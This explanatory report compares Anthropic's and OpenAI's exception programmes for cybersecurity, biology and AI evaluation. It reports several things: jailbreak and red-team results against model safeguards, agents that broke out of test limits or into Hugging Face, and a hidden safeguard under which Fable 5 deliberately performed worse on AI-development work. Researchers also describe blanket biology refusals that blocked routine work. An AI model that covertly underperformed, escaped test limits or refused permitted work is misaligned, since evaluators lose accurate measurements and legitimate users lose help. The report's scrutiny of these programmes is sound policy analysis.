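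Some defenders can get help without an exception. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, engineers and threat research to the people who protect the equipment behind power, water and transport. It also began offering free, regular scans of open-source projects by its strongest models. A water company with two security staff may get more from a visiting engineer than from an unrestricted model that nobody has time to use.

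### Serving customers

A penetration-testing firm is paid to attack other companies' systems, but Red Team Access alone covers only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval for what Anthropic calls external use. It must apply separately for each service or product and name a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its access.

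The conditions depend on how much access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff run Claude, review the results and give the customer only the finished work, such as a report. In a "constrained product", customers use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began accepting these after October, but only for defensive work and only if it can retain the data. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

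These rules follow from Anthropic's argument in August that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who can receive only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, before it opened Mythos to ordinary applicants. The argument is sound for patches but weaker for lists of unfixed flaws, which are useful to an attacker even without access to the model. Claude Security addresses this by scanning only code that the customer owns.

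OpenAI sets different limits for Daybreak users, who may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or use it in "customer-facing workflows". OpenAI directs companies that want to do these things to a separate partner programme. It is not entirely clear whether the rules allow an ordinary paid penetration test, because the client gives permission but is also a customer.

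### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI offers cybersecurity exceptions through Daybreak Trusted Access, which is part of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. The Blue tier is for defensive tasks such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. The Red tier is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

The two tiers lift different restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026), Blue removed the outer safeguards that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol kept its refusal training, so it still declined tasks such as penetration testing on a live system. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to accept such tasks and offered it through Red. Blue therefore barely changed the results on OpenAI's test of advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered nearly all of them. The previous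 Cyber model had answered only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

At first, these special models refused fewer requests than the public ones but were hardly more capable. OpenAI said in May that it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results against Sol. It was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but Sol wrote better vulnerability reports and scored higher on the standard version of a harder exploit test.

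GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5, also differs in ability from OpenAI's public models. According to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026), the company says it beats GPT-6 Astra, then a recent flagship model, on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and wrote exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A mistaken approval would therefore give an attacker skills that OpenAI's public models lack.

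That probably explains why Red approval doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but each needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI is offering the newer model to a limited number of organisations at first, with stricter identity, security and monitoring requirements.

Vetting can't remove every risk of such a model. An honest tester might use it to test one system and find that it has broken into another, much as OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Johnson reports that this training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in.

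### Which OpenAI models each tier unlocks

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Blue users normally get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but they get reduced refusals if their organisation also has Red approval. Only Red has an effect on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

The likely reason is that newer models are more dangerous. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, Axios reported. When OpenAI released Astra in September, a limited group of Daybreak organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Members can therefore also get a new model early.

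OpenAI tells applicants less about how to qualify than Anthropic does. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, the work it wants to do and any information it needs to verify the applicant, but it doesn't say which documents would be enough. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is a matter of judgement. This falls short of the objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April. A small testing firm can see what it lacks from Anthropic's list before applying, but OpenAI doesn't give it a list to check.

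### The two programmes compared

| | Anthropic: Defense | Anthropic: Red Team | Anthropic: Specialized | OpenAI: Blue | OpenAI: Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |
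| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations | Adult individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity check, description of work | Also accreditation, certified testers or similar proof | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team blocks | Identity and trust checks, intended use | The same subjects, with no list of accepted proofs |
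| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 | None stated | None stated |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now often longer | None | None stated | None stated |
| Models with looser safeguards | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Same as Defense | Same as Defense | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Blue's models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

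### What an individual can get

A freelance researcher who hunts for bugs can apply only for Defense Access at Anthropic, but it includes Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest model for this work. She has to pay for it, and on the cheapest paid plan Mythos runs only on extra usage credits. At OpenAI she can apply only for Blue, where she must choose between an older model that refuses less and GPT-6.2 with the same safeguards as everybody else.

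In August, OpenAI announced that both tiers were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November, individuals could no longer apply for the Red tier, although OpenAI notes that some may hold it as an exception.

Individuals also had a dispute with OpenAI over their data. In late October, OpenAI began telling members it would use Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and the company wanted the data only to prevent misuse.

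Each company's approach has a weakness. Anthropic gives individuals its strongest model and relies on classifiers to separate defensive work from offensive work, so an impostor who could fool the classifiers would have a very capable tool. OpenAI relies less on that distinction because it loosens restrictions for individuals only on older models. But open-weight rivals will match those models first, and a Blue approval will then give individuals little that they couldn't get without it.

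Anthropic's approach looks better for individuals on present evidence. Even after Defense approval, its classifiers blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in the Opus 5.5 tests. This suggests that an impostor would gain little help with attacks, while an honest researcher gets a stronger model for analysing malware. However, 50 tasks are a small sample, and a determined attacker would try many wordings of each request.

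Neither programme offers much to a freelance penetration tester, whose work is legitimate but involves attacking systems. She could set up a company and apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, but the route for small firms requires two certified testers. If she worked alone, she would need one of the proofs that larger firms use, such as a recent CVE credit in the company's name. She would also need the second approval before she could test a client's network.

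## How do biology exception programmes work?

A biologist working alone has even fewer options than a freelance penetration tester. In cybersecurity, independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic's biology programme excluded individual plans at launch, according to press accounts. OpenAI asks biology applicants to prove they have authority to act for an organisation. The blocks in biology also cover more ordinary work, such as designing drug molecules.

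### Why the restrictions are tighter

Victims can usually recover from a cyberattack, but a contagious pathogen keeps spreading even if police arrest the person who released it. If a company approves the wrong biologist, closing the account later won't undo an outbreak.

Permission is also a weaker safeguard in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer system can consent to an attack on it, and a contract can list which systems the consent covers. A university can authorise a virologist to grow a dangerous strain, but the method would work just as well in somebody else's laboratory. An exploit for widely used software would also work on other people's systems, though only until they install the fix. AI companies can't simply ban help with the dangerous step, because vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen and toxin researchers have to isolate the toxin.

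These problems became more pressing as the models improved. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. It also cited the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could give a false applicant a real laboratory and credentials.

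Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of its newer models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the company's tests, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent review for chemical and biological weapons. The critique also suggests that one test may have understated the model's ability because Anthropic gave it too little computing time. A million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies charge) cost $50 on Fable 5.1, while research scientists in the field earn $150 to $250 an hour at Anthropic, so a much longer run would still have been cheap. If the critique is right, a mistaken approval could do more harm than Anthropic's tests suggest.

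*Know Your Scientist* (2026) agrees with Wybitul that companies should check the user, partly because people can get around keyword filters. It points out that AI tools for predicting and designing proteins now support tasks that until recently required a specialised laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI both check the user but keep some filters even for approved scientists.

### How the block on Fable 5 narrowed

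Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and diverted almost all biology questions to an older model. At first that model was Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The company was also promoting Fable as a drug discovery tool, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biological and chemical research would go to another model.

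Anthropic announced a narrower block on August 7. The biology classifier follows what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and used the revised rules to make new training examples. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. By this time, flagged questions went to Opus 5, a stronger model than the one used in June.

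The resulting 85% cut in biology fallbacks mostly helped students, clinicians and patients asking about symptoms. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet, but it widened access almost entirely for non-specialists.

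The 85% figure counts requests, so we can infer little from it about how many scientists still needed an exception. Suppose 1,000 requests a day fell back before the change and 150 afterwards. A virologist who sent 20 of the original 1,000 could easily have sent 20 of the remaining 150.

Three weeks later, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. To qualify, the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution had to pass a verification check, and could then add the rest of the group. Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models for professional work. Proving that they ran a real laboratory did not earn them an exception, which also depends on what the laboratory does and how well it guards its accounts.

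Anthropic's own researchers had no such limit. *Claude accelerates protein design*, also from August, reports results the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while it blocked life-science research in its most capable public model. The company called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities. It also acknowledged that many of the delays in drug development come from policy and operations, which a better model does little to reduce. An exception therefore probably benefits a drug company less than the time saved at the design stage would suggest.

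Diverting a request to a weaker model can also spoil an analysis in a way that refusing it would not. If a classifier intervenes halfway through, the weaker model finishes an analysis that a stronger one started. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that matters.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

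By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some users access models without the usual output classifiers, after staff had manually checked that their organisation was legitimate, complied with company policy and protected its information.

The Life Sciences Verification Program made this a formal scheme. Anthropic developed access for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August 27, 2026. IntuitionLabs reported that the programme was still invite-only in early September, but researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2.

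Members get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Access to Opus may matter as much as access to Mythos. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. The earlier Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. These results suggest that a laboratory could do much of its approved design work on Opus, although they come from a single test that Anthropic chose, and members' safeguards may still block some tasks.

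Press accounts from September describe two kinds of permission:

- **A standard grant** covers a whole team, which has to renew it every year.
- **A high-risk grant** covers a single project, and the team has to renew it every six months.

According to the same accounts, users on individual plans could get neither at launch. That may have changed, since Anthropic revises its programmes often. On its Mythos 5.2 page, the company describes the model as available to "vetted organizations". The wording suggests that individuals are still excluded, but it isn't conclusive because it also covers the cybersecurity programme, which accepts individuals.

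Members also have to accept that Anthropic keeps their prompts and answers, by default for 30 days on Mythos models, so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run the same checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no similar option for life scientists, although drug companies also have sensitive information to protect, such as unpatented molecules.

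### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI's biology access varies by model and purpose. Trusted Access for Biology Research loosens safeguards on OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind is a separate life sciences model available only to approved users. Teams working on public health and biological defence can get access to it through Rosalind Biodefense.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and proof of authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission, so a software company applying to do virology would need to explain the connection. Applicants don't need an existing OpenAI account, which makes this route open to more applicants than the older Life Science Research Special Access Program. That programme requires an existing service agreement, and its review also covers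 biosafety and security controls.

Approved uses include clinical and public-health work, genomics, biosafety research, regulatory compliance, and developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostics. Teaching also qualifies if an institution supervises it. But each customer may do only the activities in its own approved application, so a hospital that applied to analyse patients' genomes can't move on to vaccine design under the same approval. Customers must tell OpenAI when their plans change materially.

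OpenAI also asks applicants to attest to controls against insider threats, such as a channel for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees it. A university hospital probably has most of these already, but a start-up with four scientists would have trouble separating duties among them. The contract also requires, among other things, notice within 24 hours of suspected misuse and an indemnity for some third-party claims. The form is undated, and OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version.

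GPT-Rosalind is closer to OpenAI's special cybersecurity models, because approval can unlock abilities as well as reduce refusals. OpenAI directs organisations that need its "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind. The model can analyse data on molecules, genes and proteins, and OpenAI is testing a workspace where scientists use it to examine sequencing data and plan experiments. OpenAI's *Life sciences* states that developers who want to use the model in their own software need an eligibility review and approval for their organisation.

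Companies with an Enterprise or Business agreement can request GPT-Rosalind, and laboratories at US universities can apply through a Rosalind Academic Plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Laboratories at universities elsewhere would need a business agreement. Buying a subscription or joining an approved colleague's workspace isn't enough to get access. OpenAI's application form, *Life sciences access*, also requires organisations to limit access to people with a defined and approved need, and to remove it promptly when the need ends.

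Rosalind Biodefense began on May 29, 2026, according to Blockchain News. It is open to academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams and to "mission-driven companies", provided the project has a clear public benefit. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved health or biodefence missions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early warning systems, outbreak planning and diagnostics among the uses.

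| | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | General models with looser biology safeguards | A specialised life-sciences model | GPT-Rosalind |
| Who may apply | Life-science teams; no individual plans at launch | Organisations | Enterprise and Business customers; laboratories at US universities | Teams with public-benefit projects; OpenAI has also extended access to selected governments |
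| What the approval covers | A team's work, or one project if the risk is high | Activities in the approved application | Approved users, in the products and workspaces OpenAI allows | Approved biodefence and public-health work |

### Approving a person or a project

A company can approve a person or team and apply looser safeguards to whatever they work on. Alternatively, it can approve a project and loosen the safeguards only as far as that project requires. University biosafety committees already review much laboratory work project by project.

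Approving people suits research because research changes direction. A scientist who gets an unexpected result can follow it up without asking anyone, and the company has to review each team only about once a year. But the approval also covers work that no reviewer has considered. Someone approved because of a good record in cancer research could ask about making a virus more contagious, and the approval would count in their favour.

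Approving projects individually limits how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose a laboratory has five projects that would each gain $10,000 from looser safeguards, but one, which involves altering a virus, accounts for 99% of the harm a malicious member could do. A company that approves by project can accept the other four, which keeps 80% of the benefit and removes 99% of the expected harm. If it could only accept or refuse the whole laboratory, it might have to refuse it.

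Misuse is also easier to notice when a team has described its project in advance, because a reviewer can at least ask whether a request belongs to that project. In September 2026, Anthropic cut off researchers whom it suspected of possible bioweapon work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that they disguised both their location and their purpose, in one case by connecting from an unsupported region through rented computers in the United States. Their individual requests could look legitimate. A clever attacker would choose a cover project that uses the same methods as the weapon, so advance descriptions help most against people who stray from their stated project or improvise.

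The gains from approving individual projects depend on how closely the safeguards match what was approved. If a company approves one project but switches off the classifier for all of virology, the team effectively has approval for the whole field. Writing separate classifier rules for every project would be slow. A practical compromise is a few settings, such as one for protein design and another for toxicology, with human reviewers checking whatever the settings don't cover.

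The other drawback is the administrative work. The laboratory with five projects would face ten reviews a year if each project's approval had to be renewed every six months, compared with one if the whole team had an annual grant. If reviewers fall behind, an approval could lapse and stop an experiment while cells are already growing in the incubator.

Anthropic's reported combination of the two therefore makes sense, because most teams would get a year of flexibility and the extra reviews would apply to the projects where a mistake could be catastrophic. OpenAI's general biology programme is between the two. It approves an organisation, but only for the activities in its application, and a broadly worded application could make that limit rather loose.

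Programmes need to check both the applicant and the project. An unknown applicant may use a harmless-looking project as a cover story, and a trusted scientist may propose an experiment too dangerous for any exception.

### What scientists report

Neither company appears to have published how many scientists it has approved, refused or kept waiting. In August, Anthropic referred only to its "first participants". It offered Mythos 5.1 to "a small set of vetted organizations", but that group included cybersecurity customers. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the companies approve 90% of legitimate applicants or 10%.

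Most public complaints come from people who don't fit the application process. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a mid-2026 post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes being blocked from debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results since GPT-5.6 arrived. In the blocking message, OpenAI invited eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, but the researcher believed it was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. OpenAI's application form doesn't list a US address as a requirement, though the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind does require a US university. The researcher may have confused the two.

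A doctoral student in immunology at a US institution wrote in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that the safeguards limited about half of their work. The student was in an eligible country and had five years of research experience in the field, but had the wrong kind of account, a personal subscription paid for by the department. Colleagues in the same laboratory used a mixture of individual and team plans from several companies. Supervised research of this kind could well qualify for OpenAI's programme, but somebody with authority over the laboratory or university would have to apply and then bring the personal accounts under institutional control.

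Two forum posts can't show how common these problems are, since people whose applications went smoothly have little reason to write. But they do show that the programmes work badly for legitimate scientists at institutions who buy their AI tools as individuals. The simplest remedy may be for a university to apply once and provide its staff with approved accounts, much as it already buys journal subscriptions for them.

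Users without an exception have little recourse. OpenAI suggests that they focus a biology request on safety, prevention or analysis and leave out procedural details they don't need, but it warns that rewording a request doesn't change what OpenAI allows. If its systems repeatedly block a clearly harmless request, the user can send the support team the message, the model, the time and the request's ID. That may help a student whose question about cell division triggered a classifier by mistake, but it won't help a toxicologist, whose requests OpenAI may be blocking on purpose.

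## What exceptions do people who test AI systems need?

A toxicologist who asks Claude about a molecule is using the model for research and wants its safeguards lifted. Someone who checks whether Claude would give a poisoner the same answer is studying the model itself. Depending on the purpose of the test, the tester may also want the safeguards lifted or may need them at full strength.

### Lowering safeguards or attacking them

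Testers need a model's safeguards lowered to measure what it can do, because otherwise the score partly reflects the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Since Fable 5 routes flagged cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable and Opus perform almost identically on such tasks. An outsider who could test only Fable would probably have reported a figure near 8.8%. The 88.4% figure matters more if someone steals the model or gets past the classifiers.

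Switching off the classifiers leaves the refusal training in place, so developers also make "helpful-only" versions without that training. Anthropic used one for much of its biology testing, though even that version sometimes seemed inclined to refuse or underperform. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity classifiers disabled. In that evaluation and another that summer, models acted outside the limits of the test, so this kind of access needs its own strict controls.

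Testers measure the safeguards by attacking the version the public will use. A failed attack is informative only if the model could have done the task without the safeguards, so Anthropic chose hacking tasks that older Claude models could usually complete. Its automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards.

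The result also depends on how much freedom the tester has. AISI, which tested Fable as it saw fit, found a jailbreak in only a few hours that got it to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. Anthropic and the security startup Gray Swan also ran a public bounty on similar safeguards. Of about 100,000 attempts, only two produced a jailbreak, each limited to one task.

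These findings are compatible because the bounty counted only completed tasks. But its participants, unlike a criminal with an ordinary developer account, couldn't use the programming interface, so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks.

### What testers risk under ordinary terms

A tester who asks a model for a nerve agent recipe in 200 different ways, to see whether it refuses, looks more suspicious than a poisoner who asks once. If she didn't get permission first, she has also broken the company's rules.

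*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening another account is difficult if the company has also blocked their credit card and email address.

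People who test AI systems also risk being sued. In the United States, companies can sue people who use their computers without authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and people who get around technical protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It is unsettled how far either law covers tricking a model into answering. Longpre and colleagues' main evidence for this risk is that companies have used such laws against security researchers. In their closest AI example, OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times had hacked its model while gathering evidence for a copyright case.

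These risks can influence research even if no company sues. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder topics or shared results only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking an account. The evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues and leaves out anyone who gave up on the research, so it may understate the problem. It also can't establish how common the problem is.

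### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it had penalised by mistake.

Both promises would cover research into traditional security flaws and into anything the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech. In return, researchers would test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, as is customary in software security. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta then were under their security policies.

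The proposal offers two ways to separate researchers from attackers. A company could let universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance, and hold each organisation responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. Alternatively, the company could keep control but publish its criteria, reply to applicants by a deadline and hear appeals after suspensions, ideally with an independent reviewer.

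Neither promise lowers a safeguard. A classifier would still block the tester's request, but the tester would not be punished for sending it. The proposal therefore helps people who measure safeguards far more than people who need to measure a model's full ability.

One objection is that attackers will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which a company or court can examine afterwards, so anyone who breaks the law or the agreed rules loses that protection. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but weaker for suspensions, because companies also close accounts to stop attacks in progress. If a company has to establish bad faith first, the attacker gets more attempts. Advance approval seems better in biology, where a successful test could itself produce dangerous instructions.

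A company's promise is also limited to civil claims by that company. Prosecutors can still bring charges, and producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. Delegation could also fail if companies pick only friendly universities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours writing a safe harbor into contracts with evaluators, but concedes that negotiating one may make the contracts slower and more expensive to arrange.

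A standard text would avoid much of that cost. In January, HackerOne (2026) published one called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms. According to CyberScoop, they also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

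The leading developers have given safety researchers only partial protection. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but left the scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that none of the seven developers in the original study offered comprehensive protection. In May 2026, the HackerOne record for a disclosure programme that Anthropic had closed (Anthropic 2026) included the older safe harbor for security research, but the field for the AI version was blank. That is weak evidence, since the replacement programme may have different terms.

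AI companies can protect people who test their systems without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do. It recommends protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account bans, provided they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information.

### The routes open to testers

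Government institutes get some of the deepest access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff. CAISI tested Fable 5's classifiers before and after that month's retraining and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the classifiers were "extraordinarily strong".

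The public therefore learned the verdict from the company whose product CAISI had tested. The same month, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would share its new framework for evaluating models only with participating companies.

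AISI has been more open. Anthropic's system card included the institute's finding of an early jailbreak. But AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI can still attack a public version after release, but it can't measure the underlying model unless the company provides it.

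Contracted evaluators work on the developer's terms. Anthropic gave several firms a set of tasks that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards should block. The firms mostly tested a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak until it could exploit a Firefox flaw. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Both results are useful, but we can learn little from such short contracts about what an attacker could do with months to work.

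In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Disputes over publication soon followed. Working inside a company should help evaluators see more than a finished model, but it also makes them depend on the company for information and time.

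Independent researchers can apply for a bounty. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gave accepted applicants free access to a model for authorised attacks on its biology safeguards. It paid up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they could not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company had fixed it. Secrecy protects the public until a flaw is fixed, but making it permanent also protects the company's reputation.

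An academic outside all these arrangements can test the public model and publish freely, but risks losing the account. When a request fails, she also often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter stopped it. Formal access programmes don't always help. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that some never told applicants they had been rejected, and that knowing an employee seemed to improve an applicant's chances.

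| Route | Who decides on access | Safeguards during testing | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Developer, by voluntary agreement | Lowered or on | Officials told it to pause public reports in June 2026 |
| AISI | Developer, for unreleased models and lowered safeguards | Lowered or on | Has published findings |
| Contracted evaluators | Developer, which often pays them | Lowered or on | Depends on the contract |
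| Bounty participants | Developer, from applicants | On | Only with the developer's consent |
| Unaffiliated academics | Nobody, for the public model | On | Free, but the account is at risk |

Except at AISI, testers who get more access tend to give up some freedom to publish. Some of that restriction is reasonable, since someone with a helpful-only model learns things that would help an attacker. But it also means that the people best placed to find a serious problem often need permission to describe it.

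### The hidden limits on AI research

Restrictions can affect AI researchers even when they aren't attacking a model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the original system card disclosed an unusual safeguard. If Fable detected work on building frontier language models, such as training infrastructure, it would still answer but deliberately perform worse. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users would not be notified, unlike with the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

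Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose systems might pose the same risks without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic told WIRED that it kept the safeguard secret because a hidden one is harder to probe, so the company can aim it more narrowly (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A visible one has to cover more requests and will block more harmless ones.

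Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its power over them. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect was also concerned about the secrecy. He said that developers would not know whether they had broken a rule, and that the limits could disrupt the firms that evaluate models.

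For evaluators, the secrecy was the worse problem. If an evaluator asks Fable to set up a large training run and it does badly, she can't tell without a notice whether the model lacks the skill or has been limited. She might then publish a falsely reassuring result. Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it expected those requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The limits could therefore have affected much of the work of an evaluator at one of those organisations.

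Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Evaluators can therefore set the affected runs aside. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction, arguing that a company may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, but calls hiding it a serious mistake.

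The limit on AI development remained, and neither of Anthropic's verification programmes lifts it. Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect most AI research. But an academic team studying the safety of large training runs could need the same code as a competitor would. Anthropic would have to judge people who might become its rivals or critics to grant that team an exception.

### Should a company choose its own critics?

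A company has good reasons to control who tests the most dangerous versions of its models. A careless tester could leak a jailbreak before the company fixes it, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Companies also have some incentive to pick capable testers. Amazon's discovery of a minor bypass in Fable 5 led to the model going offline for more than two weeks, so Anthropic would presumably have preferred to find the bypass first.

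But the company also has a stake in the test results. It may choose the tester, pay for the work, set the tasks and decide what to release. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluators who received too little information about a model or too little time to reach a confident conclusion. Even an honest testing firm may soften a report if it wants another contract. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which one developer commits to outside testing of its safeguards only "if we deem" that a release warrants it.

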